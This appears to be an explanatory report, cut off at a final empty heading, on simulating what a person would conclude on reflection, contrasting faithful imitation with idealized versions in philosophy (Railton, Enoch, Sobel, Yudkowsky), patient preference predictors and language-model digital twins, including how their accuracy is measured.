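# Simulating what a person would conclude on reflection: faithful imitation versus an improved version of the person

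## Imitating a person and improving on them: the two aims

Simulating what a person would conclude on reflection means building a model of a particular person and using it to estimate what they would think about a question if they had the relevant facts, enough time and a clear head. Since the nineteenth century, moral philosophers have appealed to imagined, better-informed versions of people to explain what it means for something to be good for someone. In the 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence adopted the idea as a way to specify what a very capable machine should do. In the 2020s, researchers began using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to build rough working models of individuals.

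Anyone who builds such a simulation wants both fidelity and idealization. Fidelity means that the simulation's answers match those the real person gives, or would give, as they are. Idealization covers any change that gives the simulated person knowledge, time, reasoning ability or traits the real person lacks. These aims conflict because every improvement replaces part of the person. In an example from an article on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, someone reaches for a glass of bleach that they think is water. A reader's comment beneath the article brings out the difficulty. An accurate model of this person will predict that they drink the bleach, while anyone acting on their behalf would want to give them water.

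### Why simulate someone's reflection

People often have no time to reflect on a question themselves. Voters in a representative democracy choose among parties, each offering a bundle of policies, partly because few people could weigh every policy separately. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, explores giving each citizen a software agent that weighs policies for them. In an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between randomly paired proposals, drawn from a set of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned (further trained) six language models on some of these choices and used them to predict the rest. The models tended to predict better than the rule that people always pick the proposals of the candidate on their own side.

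A citizen presumably wants the agent to express their own view, not a better one. Gudiño-Rosero's agent still idealizes the citizen slightly, because it combines their earlier preferences with contextual political information, some of which the citizen will not have. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) sets a different standard for a stand-in: the group's decision procedure should reach an equivalent outcome with the stand-in as with the person. A stand-in can meet that standard even if it gets some of the person's words wrong.

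When a patient loses the capacity to decide, doctors and relatives commonly apply substituted judgment, which means trying to decide as the patient would have. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that relatives are often wrong about this and that many find the responsibility very stressful. They propose to predict the patient's preferences with a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data, which they describe as akin to a "digital psychological twin". They have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. Another team's early version, which used somewhat different methods, was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as typical estimates for human surrogates or better. Nobody can confirm such a prediction with the patient at the time, and a patient who later recovers may have changed because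 of the illness. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), a critical reply to the proposal, starts from the same problem of patients who cannot communicate and left no instructions.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review, describes two medical standards: substituted judgment and "best interests", which selects whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. These only loosely resemble fidelity and idealization, because an idealized patient is still supposed to be the patient, while a judgment of best interests need not come from any version of them.

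Some questions would take anyone years of thought, or longer than a lifetime. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed a way to define a goal for a powerful AI without writing the goal down. The definition specifies a mathematical model of a single human brain and an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that scores possible worlds) the brain comes up with. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay that sets out the proposal before objecting to it, compares this to letting *n* be the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is easy to define, and although nobody can work it out exactly, a capable enough machine might approximate it. *Indirect decision theory* states the same idea more briefly, defining the utility U(*w*) of a world *w* as how good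 I would judge *w* to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Christiano did not consider his formalization an adequate solution to controlling AI, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

### What a simulation starts from

Christiano's proposal calls for a model of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the first full treatment of the idea of scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and then constructing a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They called this "only a theoretical technology", and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

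*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the data that emulating a brain would require: recordings of electrical activity neuron by neuron, a complete map of the connections between neurons, and molecular detail about the types of cells and connections. Researchers must record the activity while the brain is alive, but to map the connections they must chemically fix the brain after death, slice it and image the slices. With present methods, the person therefore could not judge whether the finished emulation was faithful to them. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, in which researchers have fully checked 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 identified cells. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by someone who wrote a 175-page study of the subject, predicts the first human brain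 on a computer within decades rather than years. A more recent review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, identifies the main obstacle as measuring a living brain rather than computing power. The review discusses "digital twin brains", which are models of brains and have little to do with today's digital twins.

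A digital twin, in the sense that matters here, is a language model that has data about one individual and instructions to answer as that individual. It contains nothing from the person's brain. The data are things the person has told someone:

- Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on everything from their life stories to their views on current issues. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. The researchers place a person's transcript, their survey answers or both in the text the model reads before it answers, and tell it to imitate that person.
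- *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) works from surveys alone, using a dataset with 500 input questions for each of more than two thousand people.
- Gudiño-Rosero's agents start from a volunteer's choices between policies and a few demographic facts.

No such record is complete, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) concludes that every digital twin is by design a "lossy representation" of its person. The losses are moderate for ordinary survey questions. The best prompted twins of Park and colleagues matched the person's own answers 72.8% of the time, while the people themselves matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later.

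Reflection is harder to simulate than survey answers. Sandberg and Bostrom, like Zanichelli and colleagues, distinguish a simulation in the narrow sense, which only has to match the outward results, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. (In everyday use, "simulation" covers both.) Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

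The diary also can't show what the person would conclude after ten years of thought, and neither can any interview or survey, because the person hasn't done that thinking. A brain emulation could in principle do it. A digital twin has to produce the conclusion from a record made before the thinking began, and fill any gaps with what the language model has learned about people in general.

### Idealized advisors and extrapolated volition

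Philosophers came to consider improved versions of people by asking what is good for someone. The simplest answer, "whatever they want", fails when someone wants to drink a glass of bleach without knowing what it is. Full-information accounts instead say that what is good for a person is, roughly, what they would want for themselves if they fully understood their situation and the ways their life might go, as Norlin (1995) puts it in a review of work by the philosopher Connie Rosati. Henry Sidgwick considered a view of this kind in 1874, and John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton each produced a version in the 1970s and 1980s. A person who wants to see a film has reason to look up the showing times, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would want the actual person to do, which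 makes the informed self an idealized advisor. Some extend the approach beyond a person's own good. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the popular view that what you should value at all depends on what an idealized version of you would value. Carlsmith calls this view "idealizing subjectivism" and has come to doubt that it can do what people want it to do.

Extrapolated volition has a more practical origin. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) was looking for a goal to give a superintelligent AI, and proposed that it act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. His proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but it requires extrapolating individuals. For each person, the machine starts with either a complete readout of their brain state or an approximate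 model of their mind, adds its knowledge of the world, and produces an account of what that person wants. Yudkowsky calls the step between these inputs and the account "something complicated", and most of the difficulty is there. He needs a procedure that yields an answer, while the philosophers mostly wanted a definition, which can serve its purpose even if nobody ever consults the advisor. The LessWrong article by crazy88 and a co-author distinguishes an idealized agent, which can simply be stipulated (for instance, as having infinite speed of thought), from an extrapolated agent, which has to result from changes or experiences that start from the actual person. The article then uses "ideal" for both, and this report uses "idealization" just as broadly.

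### Fred's diamond and Fred's AI

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky's intuition is that giving Fred box A does not help him, because he wanted the box with the diamond.

A strictly faithful copy of Fred asks for box A and an improved Fred asks for box B, but the two aims barely conflict. The improvement corrects only Fred's belief about where the diamond is. It keeps his desire for the diamond, which was his whole reason for the choice, and anyone who doubts that the new answer is Fred's can open the boxes and let him look. Yudkowsky remarks that in a case like this we skip the extrapolation and say "Fred wants box B", without mentioning an alternate Fred who knows where the diamond is.

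In Yudkowsky's second case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. To answer it, Fred would need a grounding in many disciplines, new skills, answers to moral questions he can't yet ask, and perhaps more intelligence, rather than one extra fact. Yudkowsky supposes that even a successful crash course would take years. Different possible future Freds would arrive at different code and probably different AIs. They would also have rejected many of the beliefs Fred grew up with, and Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognize any of these future Freds.

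In Fred's case, faithful imitation and improvement lead to almost completely different results. A faithful copy of Fred could not answer, because Fred himself has no answer. An improved Fred would have one, but it would depend more on the course he took than on what he was like before it. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard the conclusion would be to explain to today's Fred, and "spread" for how much the possible outcomes differ from each other. Still, even without any education, some of Fred's present wishes apply to things he has never heard of, mostly as objections. For example, he has never heard of paperclips or the solar system, but Yudkowsky thinks it safe to say that he would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips.

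### Ana and Ben

Most questions people would bring to a simulation probably fall between a diamond and the code of an AI. In an invented example, two people, Ana and Ben, each say how they would divide a public fund of 100 units between people now alive and people who will live centuries from now. Ana would give 80 units to the living and 20 to the future, while Ben would give 30 and 70.

Suppose Ana has two reasons. She doubts that money set aside for centuries would ever reach anyone, and she thinks people owe more to those whose needs they can see. Her doubt, like Fred's guess about the box, is about a fact, and evidence could correct it. Her sense of what people owe is not obviously a mistake. If good evidence showed that such funds do last, a better-informed Ana might lower the share for the living from 80 to 60. She might also stay at 80, if her sense of what she owes the living was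 nearly her whole reason for choosing it. Nobody could tell which from the figure of 80 alone, and her answers to a long survey might not be enough either.

Suppose a simulation gives Ana the evidence and returns 45. It could have corrected her doubt and left everything else in place. It could also have made her more sympathetic to distant people than she has ever been, and then Rosati's objection to idealized advisors applies. In Norlin's summary, a person who lacks empathy may not be moved by the wishes of an advisor who has it, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order the chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to. Norlin adds that whether real people would care what their advisors wanted is an empirical matter.

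Ben is a useful comparison because he started from a different view than Ana. If a simulated Ben sees the same evidence and also arrives at 45, the facts may settle the question for anyone who knows them. Or both simulations may have drifted to whatever the underlying language model would have said with no information about either person. One cannot tell which from the number alone. So besides asking what a better-informed Ana would say, one has to ask what would make the answer hers, rather than just an answer from someone who knows more than she does.

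## Choosing which version of the person to simulate

Whether 45 is Ana's answer depends on which Ana the simulation stands for. "What Ana would conclude on reflection" could mean what Ana would think after some reading, or what a much wiser Ana would think. The builder could ask the wiser Ana what she wants for herself, or what she wants for the actual Ana. These questions can have different answers even if the simulation makes no mistakes, so the builder has to choose one.

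### Four questions about one person

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon help. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in his reasoning about how to get what he wants.

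Railton needs only two answers from the case, milk and clear fluids. With a few invented details it gives four. Suppose that Lonnie can't stand more than a glass of plain water, and that Lonnie-Plus, who can vividly imagine every drink there is, has come to like a bitter herbal tea. Someone with a simulation of Lonnie could ask it any of these questions:

- What would Lonnie say he wants today? Milk.
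- What would he say after more learning and thought? Water, once a pharmacist has explained dehydration to him and he has thought it over.
- What would Lonnie-Plus want for himself? The bitter tea.
- What would Lonnie-Plus want the actual Lonnie to want? Weak tea with a little sugar, because he knows that Lonnie would give up on the water and spit out the bitter tea.

Asking what Lonnie would say today requires only fidelity. Asking what he would say after learning more adds some idealization, but real people do learn more, so one could check the answer by sending Lonnie to a pharmacist. Nobody can turn Lonnie into Lonnie-Plus to check the other two. Asking what Lonnie-Plus would advise Lonnie requires fidelity in two ways, because the simulation has to derive Lonnie-Plus from the real Lonnie, and Lonnie-Plus has to be right about what the real Lonnie is like, including his dislike of water.

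Fred's diamond is an easy case partly because these distinctions make little difference to which box he should get. A Fred who has learned where the diamond is, an improved Fred choosing for himself, and an improved Fred advising the actual Fred would all pick box B.

Railton thinks we can often say fairly definitely how a limited change in belief would affect what someone wants. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving for it. A large change in belief could consist of many limited ones, so Railton has some hope of extrapolating step by step to Lonnie-Plus. This works only if the order in which Lonnie learns things makes no difference in the end, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'".

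### Why Railton asks for advice

Railton is trying to say what is good for the actual person, and he points out that the improvements may give the improved person quite different interests. Lonnie-Plus presumably wants no more information for himself, just as the informed film-goer doesn't need the showing times. If Lonnie copied that wish, he would send the pharmacist away and go on drinking milk. Copying the wish for bitter tea would also leave him dehydrated, because he wouldn't drink it.

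Philosophers call the underlying mistake a conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining a thing by what would be true under a certain condition, when meeting that condition would change the thing being defined. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, presents Railton's theory as an attempt to avoid it. Railton asks Lonnie-Plus what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's actual condition and circumstances, so the answer can take account of everything Lonnie lacks.

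Railton doubts that this removes the problem completely. Lonnie-Plus may be psychologically unable to set aside his own present desires when he imagines being Lonnie. Railton adds that giving someone the knowledge and abilities to judge their own interests may "perturb" their psychology and so change what one was trying to observe. He compares this to surveys, where asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to affect the preferences they express. He concludes that such claims about a person's interests call for caution and for a theory of the interference, which he does not supply. A simulation of Ana has the same problem. If the improved Ana has come to love long policy analyses, she may well advise the actual Ana to spend her evenings reading them.

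On Railton's view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him and his situation, such as his dehydration, his existing tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the drinks available. These facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to have the fluids, but Lonnie-Plus's wanting this isn't what makes them good for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. Someone who knew all the physics might put the probability of some event at one fifth, but their judgment wouldn't make it one fifth. So a doctor who knew the relevant facts could give Lonnie the right advice without simulating anyone.

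Dehydration makes this look easier than it usually is, because almost everyone wants to be healthy. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers David, who is also miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, though it is broadcasting only boring news. Unknown to him, there is a music festival near his apartment. Would a fully informed David want the actual David to go? Zhuang thinks that every way of answering causes trouble for Railton:

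- Perhaps we can't tell unless we already know that music is good for David. Then the account is circular.
- Perhaps we can tell from David's present love of music. Then his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid, and the method fails for people who have never heard music but would love it.
- Perhaps we can tell because David would become a music fan if he were fully informed. But the actual David may feel nothing for music, and then it is hard to see why the other David's enthusiasm gives him any reason to go.

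Zhuang criticizes Railton's ambition to explain value in terms of natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinions. Someone building a simulation of David doesn't need that ambition and can predict his evening from his present love of music. But the acquired enthusiasm is still a problem, because a simulation can easily make David a music fan, and its recommendation may be useless to a man who isn't one. Railton could reply that a good advisor would consider whether the actual David could acquire the taste, just as Lonnie-Plus considers what Lonnie can bear to drink. That helps only if the simulation gets David's capacity for new tastes right, and David may not know it himself.

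### Enoch's challenge

Why should an improved Lonnie have any authority? In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raised this question about every theory that says idealized responses make things valuable, including full-information accounts of a person's good. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), David Sobel quotes Enoch's central argument and answers it.

Enoch compares improving a judge to improving a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and a flat battery wouldn't matter. In Enoch's view, improving a judge also normally makes sense because it helps the judge track an independent fact. Subjectivists can't give this reason, because they hold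 that a person's desires make things good for that person, which leaves no independent fact to track.

Subjectivists might say that informed desires give better answers than uninformed ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could give the same answers, so a theory needs something more in its favour. Subjectivists might also point out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them ordinarily try to find out what it is like. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that people believe, rightly or wrongly, in values that are there to be discovered.

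Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't work against a subjectivist who says that our ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers informed desires as a replacement that saves the important parts. Sobel observes that this is a considerable concession, because subjectivists have typically offered their theories in that spirit, and he counts Railton among them.

Sobel also thinks that Enoch overlooked the most obvious reason to idealize. In a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best, the testers might cleanse the person's palate between samples, make sure the person is equally hungry each time and change the order of the flavours. They don't need to know the right answer in advance, and they could run the test blind. The precautions help them track what it is like for this person to eat each flavour, without having to track a further fact about which flavour is best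 for the person.

For Sobel, subjectivists have good reason to care about informed desires, because accurate information makes a person's desires more truly about the options in front of them. For example, a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines and not the one she would get. Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they later say they didn't "really" want something.

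Enoch also argues that subjectivism was attractive in the first place because it tied a person's good to the person as they are, so actual desires should come first. Sobel replies that travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the desires formed on hearing the answer would seem alien. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has since argued that both critics and defenders overlook how differently idealization can function in a subjectivist theory.

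I think Sobel answers the challenge for knowledge of what the options are like, but for little else.

The appeal to accuracy gives no reason to make Ana more patient or compassionate unless that would help her see the options more accurately. Sobel himself says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast. He also mentions the argument that desires based on accurate facts are more rational because reason's job is to discover what is true, but he sets it aside because it isn't what most subjectivists had in mind. Separately, Sobel and Rosati both questioned in the 1990s whether anyone could take in an accurate forecast of every life open to them.

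### Defining a person's values or finding evidence of them

One can also treat the simulated Ana's answer as evidence of what the actual Ana values, as one treats the watch in Enoch's example as evidence of the time. This doesn't require claiming that the simulation's answer makes anything valuable.

The LessWrong article by crazy88 and a co-author distinguishes idealized advisors from extrapolated volition. A philosopher who defines a person's good by what an idealized advisor would say needs the definition to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, because a single absurd answer shows that the definition is wrong. (Carlsmith's doubts about idealizing subjectivism also concern this sort of claim.) Extrapolated volition, on the article's reading, is a technique for helping a machine learn what someone values with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. Some objections to either will therefore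 not apply to the other.

The article's example is a "parliament" of simulated versions of one person, extrapolated from different moments in their life and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. The two writers say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted, though the parliament may well be inadequate as an account of what it means for something to be good for that person.

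A definition can be correct without being specific enough to program, as a reader's comment beneath the article explains. In the comment's example, a philosophy student advises someone writing a chess program to have it make good moves. Asked what a good move is, the student says it is one that is wise, highly informed and will not later turn out to be bad. This may be true, but the programmer needs a specification that a computer can at least approximate. Similarly, "what Ana would want if she were fully informed" is only the start of a specification for a simulation of Ana.

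If the simulation is only evidence, Enoch's challenge is much weaker. The simulation then has something independent to track, namely what Ana actually values, so correcting her mistaken belief about long-term funds makes as much sense as charging the battery. But the builder has to say what that independent fact is and give a reason to believe that each improvement makes the simulation a better guide to it. Correcting Ana's factual errors probably passes this test, since those errors were hiding what her values implied. Making her more compassionate probably fails, because a simulation with compassion that Ana lacks is a worse guide to what she cares about, even if it is a better moral judge.

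The distinction also depends on what happens to the answer. People can check a watch against other clocks, but if a machine acts on the simulated Ana's answer and nobody checks it against anything, the answer is final in practice, whatever the machine's builders call it.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

Doctors and relatives already have to choose a version of the patient whenever a patient can't make their own medical decisions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive this way.

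*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two components of substituted judgment. The first is the counterfactual question of what the patient would have chosen if they had faced the present situation and been able to decide. The second is the moral claim that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. A simulation could only help with the counterfactual question, and even a perfect one would leave open whether to do what the patient would have chosen.

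To answer the question, one has to imagine a capable S deciding on behalf of the S who is in a vegetative state. An S who had recovered would not need a feeding tube, so what she wanted for herself would not help the doctors decide. Railton's advice has the same structure, but substituted judgment improves the person less. It restores the patient's capacity and adds an understanding of her present condition, but otherwise leaves her values and faults alone, including any stubbornness or distrust of doctors.

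*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes a patient's preferences as central to both substituted judgment and the best-interests standard, which looks to her well-being. Someone who accepted Railton's account of a person's good would work out S's best interests by asking what a fully informed S would want for her actual self. They would differ from a relative applying substituted judgment only in how much they improved S before asking what she would want. Someone who thinks that well-being doesn't depend on what people want would not need an improved S to work out her best interests.

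Some argue that the family's well-being should count alongside substituted judgment, even when it conflicts with what the patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues respond that such conflicts may be uncommon, because most people care about their families and would take them into account themselves.

### How well relatives predict

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) begins with the legal history of advance directives in the United States. Patients won the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance through two court cases, Quinlan and Cruzan, and a 1990 federal law requires that they be told they can put their wishes in writing. Most people never do, and existing directives often don't cover what actually happens, so relatives usually make the decision.

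The standard evidence on how well relatives predict patients' choices is *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies that compared patients' treatment choices with the predictions of their surrogates (the people who decide for them, usually relatives). According to a summary on the palliative medicine blog Pallimed, *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006), surrogates' predictions matched patients' choices 68% of the time across 16 studies, all using hypothetical situations. In most scenarios, agreement was between about 58% and 70%. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those who would have been appointed by default.

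Later writers often describe this record more harshly. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts them no higher than chance. An agreement rate of 68% on yes-or-no questions is clearly better than tossing a coin, but that is a weak standard. If 70% of patients would refuse some treatment, a stranger who always guesses "refuse" will be right 70% of the time while knowing nothing about any of them. So the 68% doesn't show how much relatives know about the particular patient, and a higher score wouldn't show how much software knows either.

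### Predicting patients' preferences with software

An early proposal would have made the stranger's guess systematic. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the formal version to 2014, when Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask many people what they would want in various medical situations, and would also ask about their general attitudes, relevant experiences, and characteristics such as age, gender, religion and education. A statistical model would then estimate the most likely preference of a patient with similar characteristics. For S, the estimate might be that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

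Critics objected that this is the wrong kind of evidence, however accurate. In a strong version, which Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Stephen John, a decision made for a patient should draw only on reasons and evidence that the patient did or would have taken into account. S would have been unlikely to decide about her own feeding tube by looking up what other women of 26 prefer. Others pointed out that patients also care about how the decision gets made. A patient might want her husband to decide even if he is likely to get it wrong.

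In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized predictor meant to answer both objections. They would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own material, such as emails, blog posts, health records and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with her doctors. People could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments during a check-up, or play through a series of forced trade-offs in an app, which might bring out values they couldn't state directly. During training, the developers could give more weight to medically relevant material than to, say, shopping history. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want the decision made, and how certain she would be about each. In S's case, it might predict that she, unlike most women in her position, would want to continue.

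Earp and colleagues add that developers should respect a person's request to leave out material that no longer represents them, such as social media posts from more than ten years ago. This lets the person decide which of their past selves the model will imitate. In their 2026 reply to critics, they define the target more precisely as the preferences and values the patient held when last autonomous.

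Patients do not always keep those preferences. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life care which found that most patients' preferences were stable, but roughly 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A model might therefore predict exactly what a healthy person thinks about a future illness and still be wrong about what the same person will think once they are ill. The paper notes that human surrogates have this problem too. Substituted judgment, as Earp and colleagues interpret it, favours the earlier person's views, while asking what the patient would say after living with the illness for a while favours the later person's. Predicting both sets of views more accurately would not settle which to use.

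Some critics doubted that language models could do the job at all. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox argued that respecting a patient requires understanding the personal reasoning behind their preferences, and that this understanding comes from knowing the patient and their story. Nathaniel Sharadin pointed out that trivial features of a prompt, such as its politeness, can substantially change a model's output, so it is hard to say which output is the model's actual prediction about the patient.

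Biller-Andorno and colleagues, another group of critics, add that researchers still do not agree on how to evaluate such models. Earp and colleagues reply that people are also sensitive to wording, that prompting techniques are improving, and that only experiments can show whether the remaining errors are tolerable.

Starke and Jox have since built the prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate. That is close to the 68% for relatives in the 2006 review, but the two figures come from different people answering different questions, and the developers compared their system with published estimates. Earp and colleagues recommend a fairer test, in which researchers ask people who can still decide what they would choose in hypothetical cases, then compare their answers with what their relatives and the software predict for the same cases. Researchers could also study people shortly before they lose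 capacity and, where possible, after they recover.

Another test is whether a model responds to a patient's values at all. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) keeps the medical case fixed and changes one sentence, in which the patient says, for instance, that quality of life matters more to them than length of life. Twelve such statements cover both ends of six scales, such as tolerance for risk and concern about cost, and one further version states no preference. Four language models each recommend a treatment, rate how aggressive it is from 1 to 5, and report whether the patient's values influenced the recommendation. Comparing the ratings with the reports can reveal when a model mentions the patient's values but recommends what it would have recommended anyway.

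*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalized predictor and proposes a different AI system. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues for digital tools that help people make their own choices, so that others have less to infer. The predictor could also help people choose for themselves. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style, who would use it to draft an advance directive while the person is still well. The person could then read the draft, correct whatever the model got wrong, and sign it.

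## Building a copy of the person and measuring its accuracy

The simulation has to start with a copy of Ana as she is, whether the builder wants a faithful imitation or an improved version. If the copy is wrong about her, nobody can tell whether a surprising answer comes from better information or from an error in the copy. Copying her is also the easiest step to check, because Ana can answer the same questions herself.

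### Prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning

The simplest way to make a digital twin is to put the person's data into the prompt (the text given to the model before it responds), as Park and colleagues do with their interviews. Their AI interviewer works through 99 scripted questions, starting with the person's life story. After each answer, a language model decides whether to move on or ask a follow-up question. For example, someone who mentions enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire might be asked about favourite trails. Each person got about 82 follow-up questions.

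*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) builds twins from survey answers instead. It uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each spent nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover cognitive abilities, economic preferences, common biases in judgment, reactions to prices, and 14 demographic facts such as age, income and religion. The model reads all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, before it answers a new survey as that person.

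These prompts seem to contain more detail than necessary. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long, with personality scores in place of individual answers, worked about as well. Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, and the twins still matched 67.1% of people's survey answers, compared with 69.4% with the whole transcript.

An archive of messages can be far too long for a prompt, so some systems search it for relevant passages each time the twin has to reply, a method called retrieval. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built such a twin of their lead author from 434,085 messages that he and his correspondents exchanged between 2013 and 2024. They split the archive into passages of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Whenever someone wrote in a chat, the system added the 50 passages closest in meaning to the conversation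 to the prompt, along with the author's personality scores, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Retrieval is less suited to questions about values, because a message that reveals what someone thinks they owe to strangers may be about a different subject from the question, and then the search will probably miss it.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A developer can train it on one person's writing, as Earp and colleagues propose for patients, or on many people's answers. Park and colleagues did the latter with Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download and modify. They trained it on some participants' interviews and surveys, together with those participants' answers to the test questions. They then used it to predict the answers of people who weren't in the training data, with those people's interviews and surveys in the prompt. The model learns from this training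 how people's accounts of their lives relate to their opinions, but all its information about Ana still comes from the prompt.

The best method may depend on what the twin is for. In Wellyanto and colleagues' Individual Turing Test, a volunteer's acquaintances ranked candidate replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Fine-tuning better captured the volunteer's everyday chat style, while methods based on retrieval or memory did better on personal opinions and preferences. Opinions matter more than chat style for simulating Ana's reflection.

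### Ways of measuring accuracy

Peng and colleagues take the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divide it by the length of the scale, and subtract the result from one:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute difference) / (range of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers then average these scores over everyone who answered the question.

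A model can score well on this measure without any information about individuals, like the stranger who guesses "refuse" for every patient. Suppose people are asked how many of the 100 units should go to the living, and the model predicts 55 for everyone. Ana's real answer is 80 and Ben's is 30, so the model is off by 25 both times and scores 0.75. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always predicting the midpoint would also score 0.75.

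Park and colleagues use a stricter measure for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. A twin's answer counts as correct only if it is the option the person chose. Random guessing gets 35% of these questions right.

Many researchers also divide a twin's accuracy by the person's test-retest reliability, which is how well the person's answers match their own earlier ones, and call the result relative accuracy. For Park's best prompted twins, 72.8% divided by 79.5% gives 92%. This adjustment is sensible because a twin shouldn't be marked down for failing to predict answers that people give almost at random. However, a twin's accuracy can exceed the person's test-retest reliability. Suppose Ana has an 80% chance of answering yes each time she is asked a question, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²),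 but a twin that always answers yes will match her 80% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 118%. The method also treats every changed answer as noise, even if the person spent the time between tests thinking the question over.

None of these measures directly shows whether twins capture the differences between people. To test that, researchers calculate the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, one question at a time. The correlation is high if the people who gave higher answers have twins who also gave higher answers. Suppose Ana answers 80 and Ben answers 30, while their twins answer 55 and 5. Both twins are 25 units too low, so their accuracy is 0.75, the same as that of a model that answers 55 for everyone. But the twins correctly predict that Ana would give the living 50 units more than Ben would.

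### How much knowing the person adds

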